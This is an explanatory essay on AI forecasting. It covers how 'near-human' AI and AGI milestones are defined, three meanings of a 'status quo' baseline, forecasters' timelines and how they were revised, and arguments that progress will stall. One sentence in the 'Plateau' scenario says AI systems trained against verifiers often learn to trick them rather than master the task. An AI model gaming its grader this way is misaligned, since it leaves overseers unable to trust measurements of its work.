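# Near-human AI: when it arrives, how long it lasts, and whether today's world is the right baseline

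## What "not quite human-level" and "status quo" mean in AI forecasting

Near-human AI matches or beats skilled people at much cognitive work but is clearly worse at some of it, so it cannot yet replace them in all of that work. The near-human stage begins with the first such AI and ends with AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI of December 2026 is in that stage. Forecasts of when the stage will end range from the next few years to past the middle of the century, and planners in companies and governments disagree about what to assume until then.

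In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive to different definitions of the term. They do not think definitions explain all of it, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. "Status quo" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean that AI stops improving, that it keeps improving as it has, or that the society around it stays the same.

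### Human level is not one point

AI improves at different speeds in different subjects, which the term "human-level" obscures by suggesting a single scale. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Yet AI is weak at things most people never think of as skills. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems. Language and knowledge of facts were among the strongest. Action planning was among the weakest, as was object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, which infants acquire early. The ranking compares a system's abilities with each other, not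 with people's, and the best models of December are newer than those in the study. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), the institute, which is Google DeepMind's forum for essays on AGI, also wrote in September 2026 that current systems fail at some basic tasks, though it expects those gaps to close soon.

Great strength in one area is weak evidence that an AI is generally competent, although it is fair evidence for a person, because people who can do research mathematics can nearly always do the easy things too.

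*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" also has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to combine abilities, and people fail at things that are trivial for a machine, such as arithmetic with large numbers. It concludes that human level is only a sociological comparison. That seems too strong for forecasting, because a comparison with a particular group of people on particular tasks can still turn out true or false, as long as the forecaster specifies both.

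*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do so. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. An AI and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, and the AI's result for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Averaging the ten percentages can mislead badly. If one AI outperforms 99% of people in nine faculties and 20% in the tenth, while another outperforms 60% in all ten, the first has the higher average, 91 against 60, but only the second outperforms the typical adult in every faculty. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a total score of 57%, with a well-educated adult as 100%, but that total similarly hides a critical deficit the paper found in long-term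 memory storage.

Another approach uses the whole range of human ability as its reference point instead of an "average person" or an "expert". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) grades tasks by how few people can do them. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and about one person in B⁵ succeeds at level 5. Researchers fit the base B to human test results. If B were 10, about one person in a thousand could do a level-3 task.

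*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms and wages, defines AI thresholds across several abilities at once. Each person has a score on each competence and so is a point in space. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. The paper uses "minimal AGI", in its own sense, for an AI inside the hull, and "superintelligent" for an AI that dominates the hull, which means beating every point in it on every competence. Suppose one person scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in planning, and another scores 4 in mathematics and 8 in planning. An AI that scores 6 in both is inside the hull, because it lies on the line between them. To dominate the hull, an AI would need more than 9 in mathematics and more than 8 in planning. AI in December 2026 is roughly like a system that scores 20 in mathematics and 2 in planning, which meets neither definition and could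 not meet either by improving in mathematics alone.

AI will probably never be human-level in the everyday sense of resembling a person. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, pointed out that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on any list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same prediction about the first AGI, on the grounds that current models are already superhuman in many respects.

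### The milestones forecasters use

Forecasters therefore predict dates for more specific milestones. Those below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, although the automated coder is narrow and could arrive before or after Minimal AGI.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his proposed test. The AI must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system must search for months without finding a weak point. The test measures an AI's worst ability, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not help it pass. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Legg still thought it was too early to declare AGI. Minimal AGI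 does not require expertise, which Legg reserves for "full AGI", a system that covers the whole range of human ability, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The definition also ignores cost, so a minimal AGI could be too expensive for anyone to employ.

The term "automated coder" comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI can meet this definition without being able to do everything the engineers do. The definition covers only software engineering, so it leaves out most of the economy and the parts of AI research that are not engineering, such as choosing which experiments to run.

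The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Its definition of AGI, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercially available AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is the most exact of the definitions, but it leaves out physical work, the best tenth of professionals, up to a tenth of the tasks in each job, and any AI that a company keeps to itself. The excluded tasks could matter a good deal, because a person would keep the job if those tasks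 included one for which a client insists on a person.

Definitions also differ on cost. Muehlhauser suggested one that requires a machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, but lets it cost up to 10,000 times as much as that worker, which is 2,000 times what LEAP allows. Muehlhauser also noted that the right definition depends on the concern. Someone interested in jobs would want human-level cost, while someone interested in losing control of AI might ignore cost and look only at a few occupations, such as computer security and negotiation.

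The AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, use the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person working at a computer can do, and works alone for hours, days or weeks. It also runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This description leaves out which work such a system could take over, and it is unclear whether it describes the least capable system that would count as "powerful AI" or one in the middle of the range. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes the description at length and adds its own interpretation, which is that the AI could run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, and do the vast majority of white-collar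 jobs that people can do remotely.

The AI Futures Project also defines top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It marks the end of the near-human stage. The definition sets no requirements for cost, speed or having a body. No individual human meets it, since only a large collection of top experts has that range. The online essay Keep the Future Human makes the same point about a very similar definition.

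Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on how much better it must be. *Organizing Intelligence* requires only that it dominate the human hull, a standard not far from top-expert-dominating AI. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. Two forecasters who both predict "superintelligence by 2035" may therefore mean very different systems.

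Nearly all of these milestones mark when a capability first exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this from when widely used products include the capability, and from when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 can both be right.

### Three meanings of "status quo"

A baseline is what a forecaster or planner assumes will happen unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise. Under the no-change baseline, AI's abilities and effects stay at about their present level. Under the trend baseline, abilities keep improving at their recent rate. Under the unchanged-institutions baseline, laws, companies and international relations stay much as they are while AI improves.

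Each sense of "status quo" can seem like the modest assumption that things will go on as they are. An engineer who says this may mean that AI models will keep improving at the current yearly rate, while a civil servant may mean that next year's models will do what this year's do.

Someone can accept one baseline without accepting the others. A planner who expects steady improvement in AI but writes for today's regulators and companies accepts the trend baseline and unchanged institutions, and rejects no change. A single expectation can also be a reason to reject two baselines. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current investment and improvement will persist, but they list what might stop them: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. Someone who expects severe regulation therefore rejects unchanged institutions and, for the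 same reason, the trend.

Even if AI abilities stopped improving, AI's effects could keep changing because the same work would become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few laboratories can pay for now. The estimate assumes a decade of continued progress in hardware and algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it could be off by some orders of magnitude. Even so, it is a serious objection to the inference that the economy would be stable if models stopped improving.

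### The same starting point, twelve months on

Time horizons show how far the baselines diverge. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an evaluation organisation, calculates time horizons from over a hundred software tasks and keeps a running record in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A three-hour horizon means that the tasks would take a skilled person three hours, not that the AI works for three hours.

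In May 2026 METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 3.1 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. Twelve months on:

| Assumption | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.1 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | about 10 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 31 hours |

The doubling rates are illustrative. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the 80% horizon may not grow at the same rate. The 3.6-month rate is slightly faster than the four months that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project took as a median estimate in early 2026. Either the seven-month or the 3.6-month rate could be called "the recent trend", so the trend baseline covers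 a range of assumptions and depends on the period chosen. It also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledges. After two years, the slower rate gives a horizon of about 33 hours and the faster one about 315. The unchanged-institutions baseline gives no figure, since it is compatible with every row.

Many forecasts fall between the rows. When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months from there, it would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in autumn 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies progress, but slower than either trend.

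### Medians and conditional forecasts

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year, with some probability left for "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster with a median of 2035 may well put a quarter of the probability before 2030, and would not be much surprised by 2045. Redwood Research argues in Anthropic's favour that one miss is weak evidence against a 50% forecast, but adds that the forecaster should still admit the miss and update. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, the margins of error widen so quickly that a median may be of little use for decisions.

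A conditional forecast gives the probability or date of one thing, assuming that something else happens. In a survey Muehlhauser describes, leading AI scientists gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machines, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". Their answers don't measure how likely a disruption is. A baseline is often a condition of this kind that the forecaster has not written down.

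LEAP's result on AGI is conditional too, and quoting it without the condition changes its meaning. LEAP asked its panel when a majority of the panel's members would agree that AGI, as LEAP defines it, exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Treating these medians as one person's forecast gives an unconditional chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%), and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% only in about 2057.

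## When forecasters expect AI to match people

Forecasts from 2026 put human-level AI, variously defined, anywhere from 2027 to the middle of the century. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which marks the end of the near-human stage, will arrive before 2028.

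Two co-founders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, also expect AGI soon, though they define it differently. The Decoder reported that Legg saw a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. By 25 November 2026, he had provisionally put the chance of its arrival before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) explains that Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

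Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels Patel's change of mind "superintelligence by 2030", which is stronger than Patel's wording requires. Patel also hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a series of odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

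LEAP's panels and Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, both provide group forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on the Metaculus questions about "weak" and "strong" AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median or stated date | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | None stated |
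| AI Futures authors | Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | None stated | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | Nov 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional |
| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Nov 2026 | AI matching the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Metaculus | 2025 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI | About 2030 | None stated |
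| Scott Alexander | By June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% before 2029 for an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

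Hassabis and Patel gave no probabilities for their dates, so it is hard to tell whether they meant a median, a most likely year or a date by which they were fairly confident AI would match people.

### How much of the spread comes from the question

For the two latest dates in the table, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. After a system meets LEAP's definition, evidence still has to build up across every non-physical occupation until there is enough to persuade the panel's sceptics. A panellist who expects such a system in 2040, and thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045.

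The institute's account of the survey also gives two versions of the definition. In the main text, the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, while in a footnote it must exceed the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard of quality, so a panellist who had it in mind could reasonably have given a later year.

LEAP's answers are also older than most of the others. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, three days after METR added Anthropic's Mythos preview to its record, so many panellists had probably answered without seeing that result.

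The AI Futures forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. LEAP's question has no such condition. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push it past 2028. The unconditional chance is 70% of 60%, or 42%, so the same beliefs put the median before the end of 2028 with the condition and after it without. The difference matters more than usual here because Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same article. If governments took that advice, AI could arrive much later without proving the forecast wrong. The AI Futures forecasters made the condition explicit only in the summer of 2026. Their earlier documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them did not, which makes their older dates harder to compare.

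An older survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, shows how much the wording of a question can change the answer. It asked thousands of AI researchers about two milestones. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say the dates are 69 years apart because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't seem right, since the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Much of the gap probably comes from what respondents imagine when they read the two phrases. Sarma and colleagues also report that a change of framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when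 the definition stays the same.

There is, however, a gap between what AI can do and what it is doing, and Alexander's forecasts put it at about ten years. Alexander's median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, with an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. Adding the two gives about 2044, though only approximately, because medians do not add exactly. A journalist could fairly report either "Alexander expects AGI in 2034" or "Alexander expects AI to do half of office work in the mid-2040s".

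A headline can also give the most likely year as if it were the median. Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, three years before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later because AI could arrive many decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it.

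### What remains when the milestone is the same

These differences cannot explain all the disagreement in the table. LEAP's median expert gave, in effect, a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If LEAP's limit on running costs, the need for agreement and the possibility of a slowdown together add five years, the same expert would give about a 20% chance by 2034 of a system roughly like the one in the AI Futures forecasts. The AI Futures forecasters give that system a 35–65% chance before 2028. Five years is a guess, but even ten would leave a wide gap.

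LEAP's question about METR's 80% time horizon is a cleaner test because it leaves little room for interpretation. The groups disagreed about when AI would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so it had to grow a little more than fivefold. If it doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours early in 2027, about three years before the expert median and ten years before the public's.

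People who accept the AI Futures Project's milestones also disagree. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI news, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes a later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI. The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research, which the AI researcher would do quickly. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines usually disagree with this. They expect progress outside AI research to wait on things like collecting data in other fields. On that view, strong evidence that AI is automating AI research is hardly any evidence about when AI will match the best lawyers or managers.

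In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid 2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid 2030, though both used the same model and data. Little of this gap comes from their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, which were four months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 10.4 doublings, so an extra half month per doubling adds only about five months. The rest of the gap must come from judgements that are harder to check, such as how long a horizon an automated coder needs and how much AI will speed up its own development on the way.

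Forecasters' stated medians can also change on closer inspection. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update first said their dates fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely at the numbers, the commenter reported being close to Lifland on both milestones, but expecting an automated coder sooner and top-expert-dominating AI later.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists four questions that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from people who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

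- How broad a range of skills must AI have before it can improve itself without people? Great coding is clearly too little, but nobody knows whether AI needs the insight of a star researcher or could make up for mediocre judgement with numbers and speed.
- Do current models lack some crucial ability that current methods can hardly train, such as learning from few examples or original insight?
- Does training on tasks that a computer can check also improve performance on tasks that it cannot?
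- If AI does take over AI research, will a shortage of computing power for experiments hold progress back anyway? Wiblin thinks that replacing all of a company's staff might only double the pace, or might raise it 20-fold.

None of these is about the meaning of AGI, and Wiblin reports knowing no more about the first than a year earlier.

### Earlier, later, earlier again

Forecasts moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began and 2028 when it came out in April 2025.

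For most of 2025, forecasts moved the other way, toward later dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that OpenAI had probably not built GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model. This suggested that the company saw weak returns from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Greenblatt also extrapolated time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. At one doubling every 170 days, AI would need four years to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. That is nearly 400-fold growth, which implies a starting point of about 26 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as it had seemed.

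The general mood also became more pessimistic. Wiblin recalls that reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, that agents were too unreliable to use, and that guests on Patel's podcast kept saying AI still lacked something major, such as the ability to learn continually on the job. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group made much of that change because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

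Wiblin now thinks some of this pessimism was a misreading. From September 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, rose two to three times faster than before, and it did not slow down in late 2025. GPT-5 disappointed the public but was on trend.

Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and by December Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than their earlier estimate of every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by the newer Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. If time horizons grow at a simple exponential rate, that cut saves 1.6 doublings,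 or about six months if each doubling takes four months. So a good part of Kokotajlo's revision came from his changed opinion of what an automated coder requires, and the rest came from new measurements of how fast time horizons are growing.

Greenblatt also changed direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but it was around 20 times longer. AI was therefore useful at a lower level of general ability than Greenblatt had thought, which was a reason to expect faster progress that year.

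In March Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works for the US government, wrote that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. In January Wiblin had said that fully automated AI research would be a shock in 2027 and would start to feel plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July Wiblin shortened this forecast by about a year, finding full automation imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. Wiblin cited useful agents, soaring revenue at AI companies, Anthropic's reports of faster research, a jump in ability with Mythos, and evidence that letting models think for longer costs less than Wiblin had feared. AI's continued weakness at messy real-world tasks, such as running a shop, was evidence against the shorter forecast.

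By autumn, forecasts were changing faster. Hassabis now expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). Patel cited AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect it sooner. In July, when AI had disproved one well-known geometric conjecture, Wiblin had given mathematics little weight, arguing that it suits AI unusually well and is weak evidence of how AI will do at messier work.

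The largest revision followed a METR report in early November on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures authors, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. After the report, all of them expected one in 2027. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. In December 2025 they had moved their dates later, in large part because they expected smaller speed-ups, and the new estimate undercut that reasoning.

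Forecasts from LEAP's panels changed less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The average forecast rose by 0.20 among the experts and 0.39 among the superforecasters. Only 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, so these larger changes partly cancelled out in the average.

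### Why a predictable revision is a sign of underreaction

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In symbols, E[*p*ₜ₊₁] = *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability at time *t* and E is the expected value given everything known at *t*. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030, but thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 50% and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 30%. The weighted average is 46%, so they already have grounds for that figure and are underreacting by saying 40%.

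The rule applies to the average revision, so a forecaster can expect many small moves one way if a rare large move the other way balances them. An 80% chance of rising to 45% and a 20% chance of falling to 20% average out to exactly 40%. Similarly, forecasters who give some probability to AI progress stalling should move their dates slightly earlier each quarter that it doesn't stall. Median dates can also drift later without any error by the forecaster. If AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median would always be about 6.6 years away, so each year without AGI would make the median date a year later.

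The record of revisions is therefore weaker evidence of underreaction than it looks. Forecast dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, but the direction reversed in 2025 and again in 2026, so anyone who expected the early trend to continue would have been wrong in 2025. AI Futures shortened its timelines in April, August and November 2026, but three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. Dozens of forecasters moved together in November, but most of them were reacting to the same METR report, so their revisions don't count as dozens of independent observations.

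Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every group of forecasters, Todd included, had underestimated how fast AI would progress over the previous 18 months. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from November. He thinks many people were belatedly revising views they should have revised months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going.

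Tadepalli thinks people are now updating too quickly, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Overreacting breaks the same rule, because it makes a later correction predictable. If Tadepalli is right, forecasters who moved their date for top-expert-dominating AI to 2027 because of a report about AI research will, on average, have to move it later, even if the superhuman AI researcher arrives on time.

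## The view that the world will stay much as it is

People who expect the world to stay much as it is may think that AI's abilities will soon stop improving, or nearly stop. This stall version leads to the no-change baseline. Or they may think that abilities will keep rising, but that people, companies and governments will take decades to reorganise around them. This slow-spread version is compatible with the trend baseline for abilities, and supports assuming that institutions will stay the same for at least some years.

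People can easily mistake evidence for one version for evidence for the other. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the slow-spread version, gained some sympathisers when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed the public in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which does not depend on models disappointing people.

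### Why "no change" is hard to beat

A general argument about forecasting supports both versions of the view. Most dramatic changes that people predict for a particular year do not happen that year, so someone who always answers "no" will usually be right without knowing anything about the subject.

Suppose 5% of such predictions come true. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always saying 0% gives an average penalty of 0.05. An expert who gives every prediction a 30% chance gets 0.05 × 0.7² + 0.95 × 0.3², or 0.11, which is more than twice as bad. To score better than always saying 0%, the expert has to tell which predictions belong to the 5%.

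The history of AI has plenty of failed predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the slow-spread version in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They recall that the organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth hoped ten people could make significant progress in two months towards what we now call AGI. Narayanan (2026) gives a more recent example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years. Their numbers have since grown, although they have taken up AI enthusiastically. Hinton was wrong about what AI would do to a profession, so his mistake supports the slow-spread version much more than the stall version.

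The argument from persistence weakens over longer periods. A change with a 5% chance of happening each year is very unlikely to happen next year, but it has a 64% chance of happening within 20 years.

A no-change forecast fails for quantities that are growing steadily. If we measure AI's time horizon in doublings, exponential growth becomes a straight line. Let *g* be the average yearly growth and *σ* the standard deviation of yearly growth, and suppose deviations from the average are independent from year to year. A no-change forecast made *h* years ahead then has an expected squared error of *σ*²*h* + *g*²*h*². A forecast that extends the average growth of the past *n* years has an expected squared error of *σ*²*h* + *σ*²*h*²/*n*, where the second term comes from having to estimate *g*. The trend forecast is therefore better for any *h* if *g* is greater than *σ*/√*n*.

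Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of seven months over about six years, so *g* is about 1.7 doublings a year. Even if *σ* were as large as one doubling, *σ*/√*n* would be only about 0.4. Three years ahead, the typical error would then be about 5.4 doublings for the no-change forecast and 2.1 for the trend forecast.

Laws, job descriptions and treaties do not grow at a steady rate, so "no change" is a much better first guess about them than about AI's abilities. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that it was once fair to assume AI could not do a given thing until someone showed that it could, but that this default should change because so many such assumptions have failed.

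Trends do end, though. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), a fictional timeline posted on the forum LessWrong, opens with the last astronauts leaving the Moon in December 1972. People had gone from no spaceflight to walking on the Moon in just over a decade, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected them to go much further. The derivation above assumes that whatever drove past growth is still there, so anyone arguing that AI will stall has to identify what it will run out of.

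### The case that abilities will stall

The most popular explanation for why AI progress might stall is a shortage of data. Language models learned mostly from text on the internet, and the supply of good text is limited. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one called "Plateau". It assumes that once models have used this text, extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, and that artificial data is too expensive and ineffective to fill the gap. In this scenario, companies turn to training by trial and error, in which a program called a verifier grades the AI's attempts. But every field needs its own verifier, and AI systems often learn to trick it instead of mastering the task. The systems get much better at narrow tasks but still lose track of long ones.

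A shortage of money could also stall progress. If each step forward needs a training run several times larger than the last, spending has to grow exponentially to keep progress steady. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run and triples its budget every year would be spending $729 billion after six years. In "Plateau", a trade war and a weak economy scare off investors well before that. This argument supports a slowdown better than a complete stop, because a fixed budget buys more AI every year as long as research keeps cutting the cost of computing.

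AI researchers could also run short of new ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this possibility, although their main argument does not depend on it. They write that AI researchers have always crowded around popular ideas, and that they neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields where more papers are published. AI researchers publish a great many papers, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade.

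In the scenario "Plateau", progress has largely stopped by late 2026. Early in 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt to restart it, training a model with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending the gains are modest, AI shares crash, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and familiar tool. In the other, this single training run ends the stall, and within months criminals are using freely available AI agents to attack companies and local governments. The Centre for Future Generations also writes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even if progress stalled, wider use of existing AI would change work and culture.

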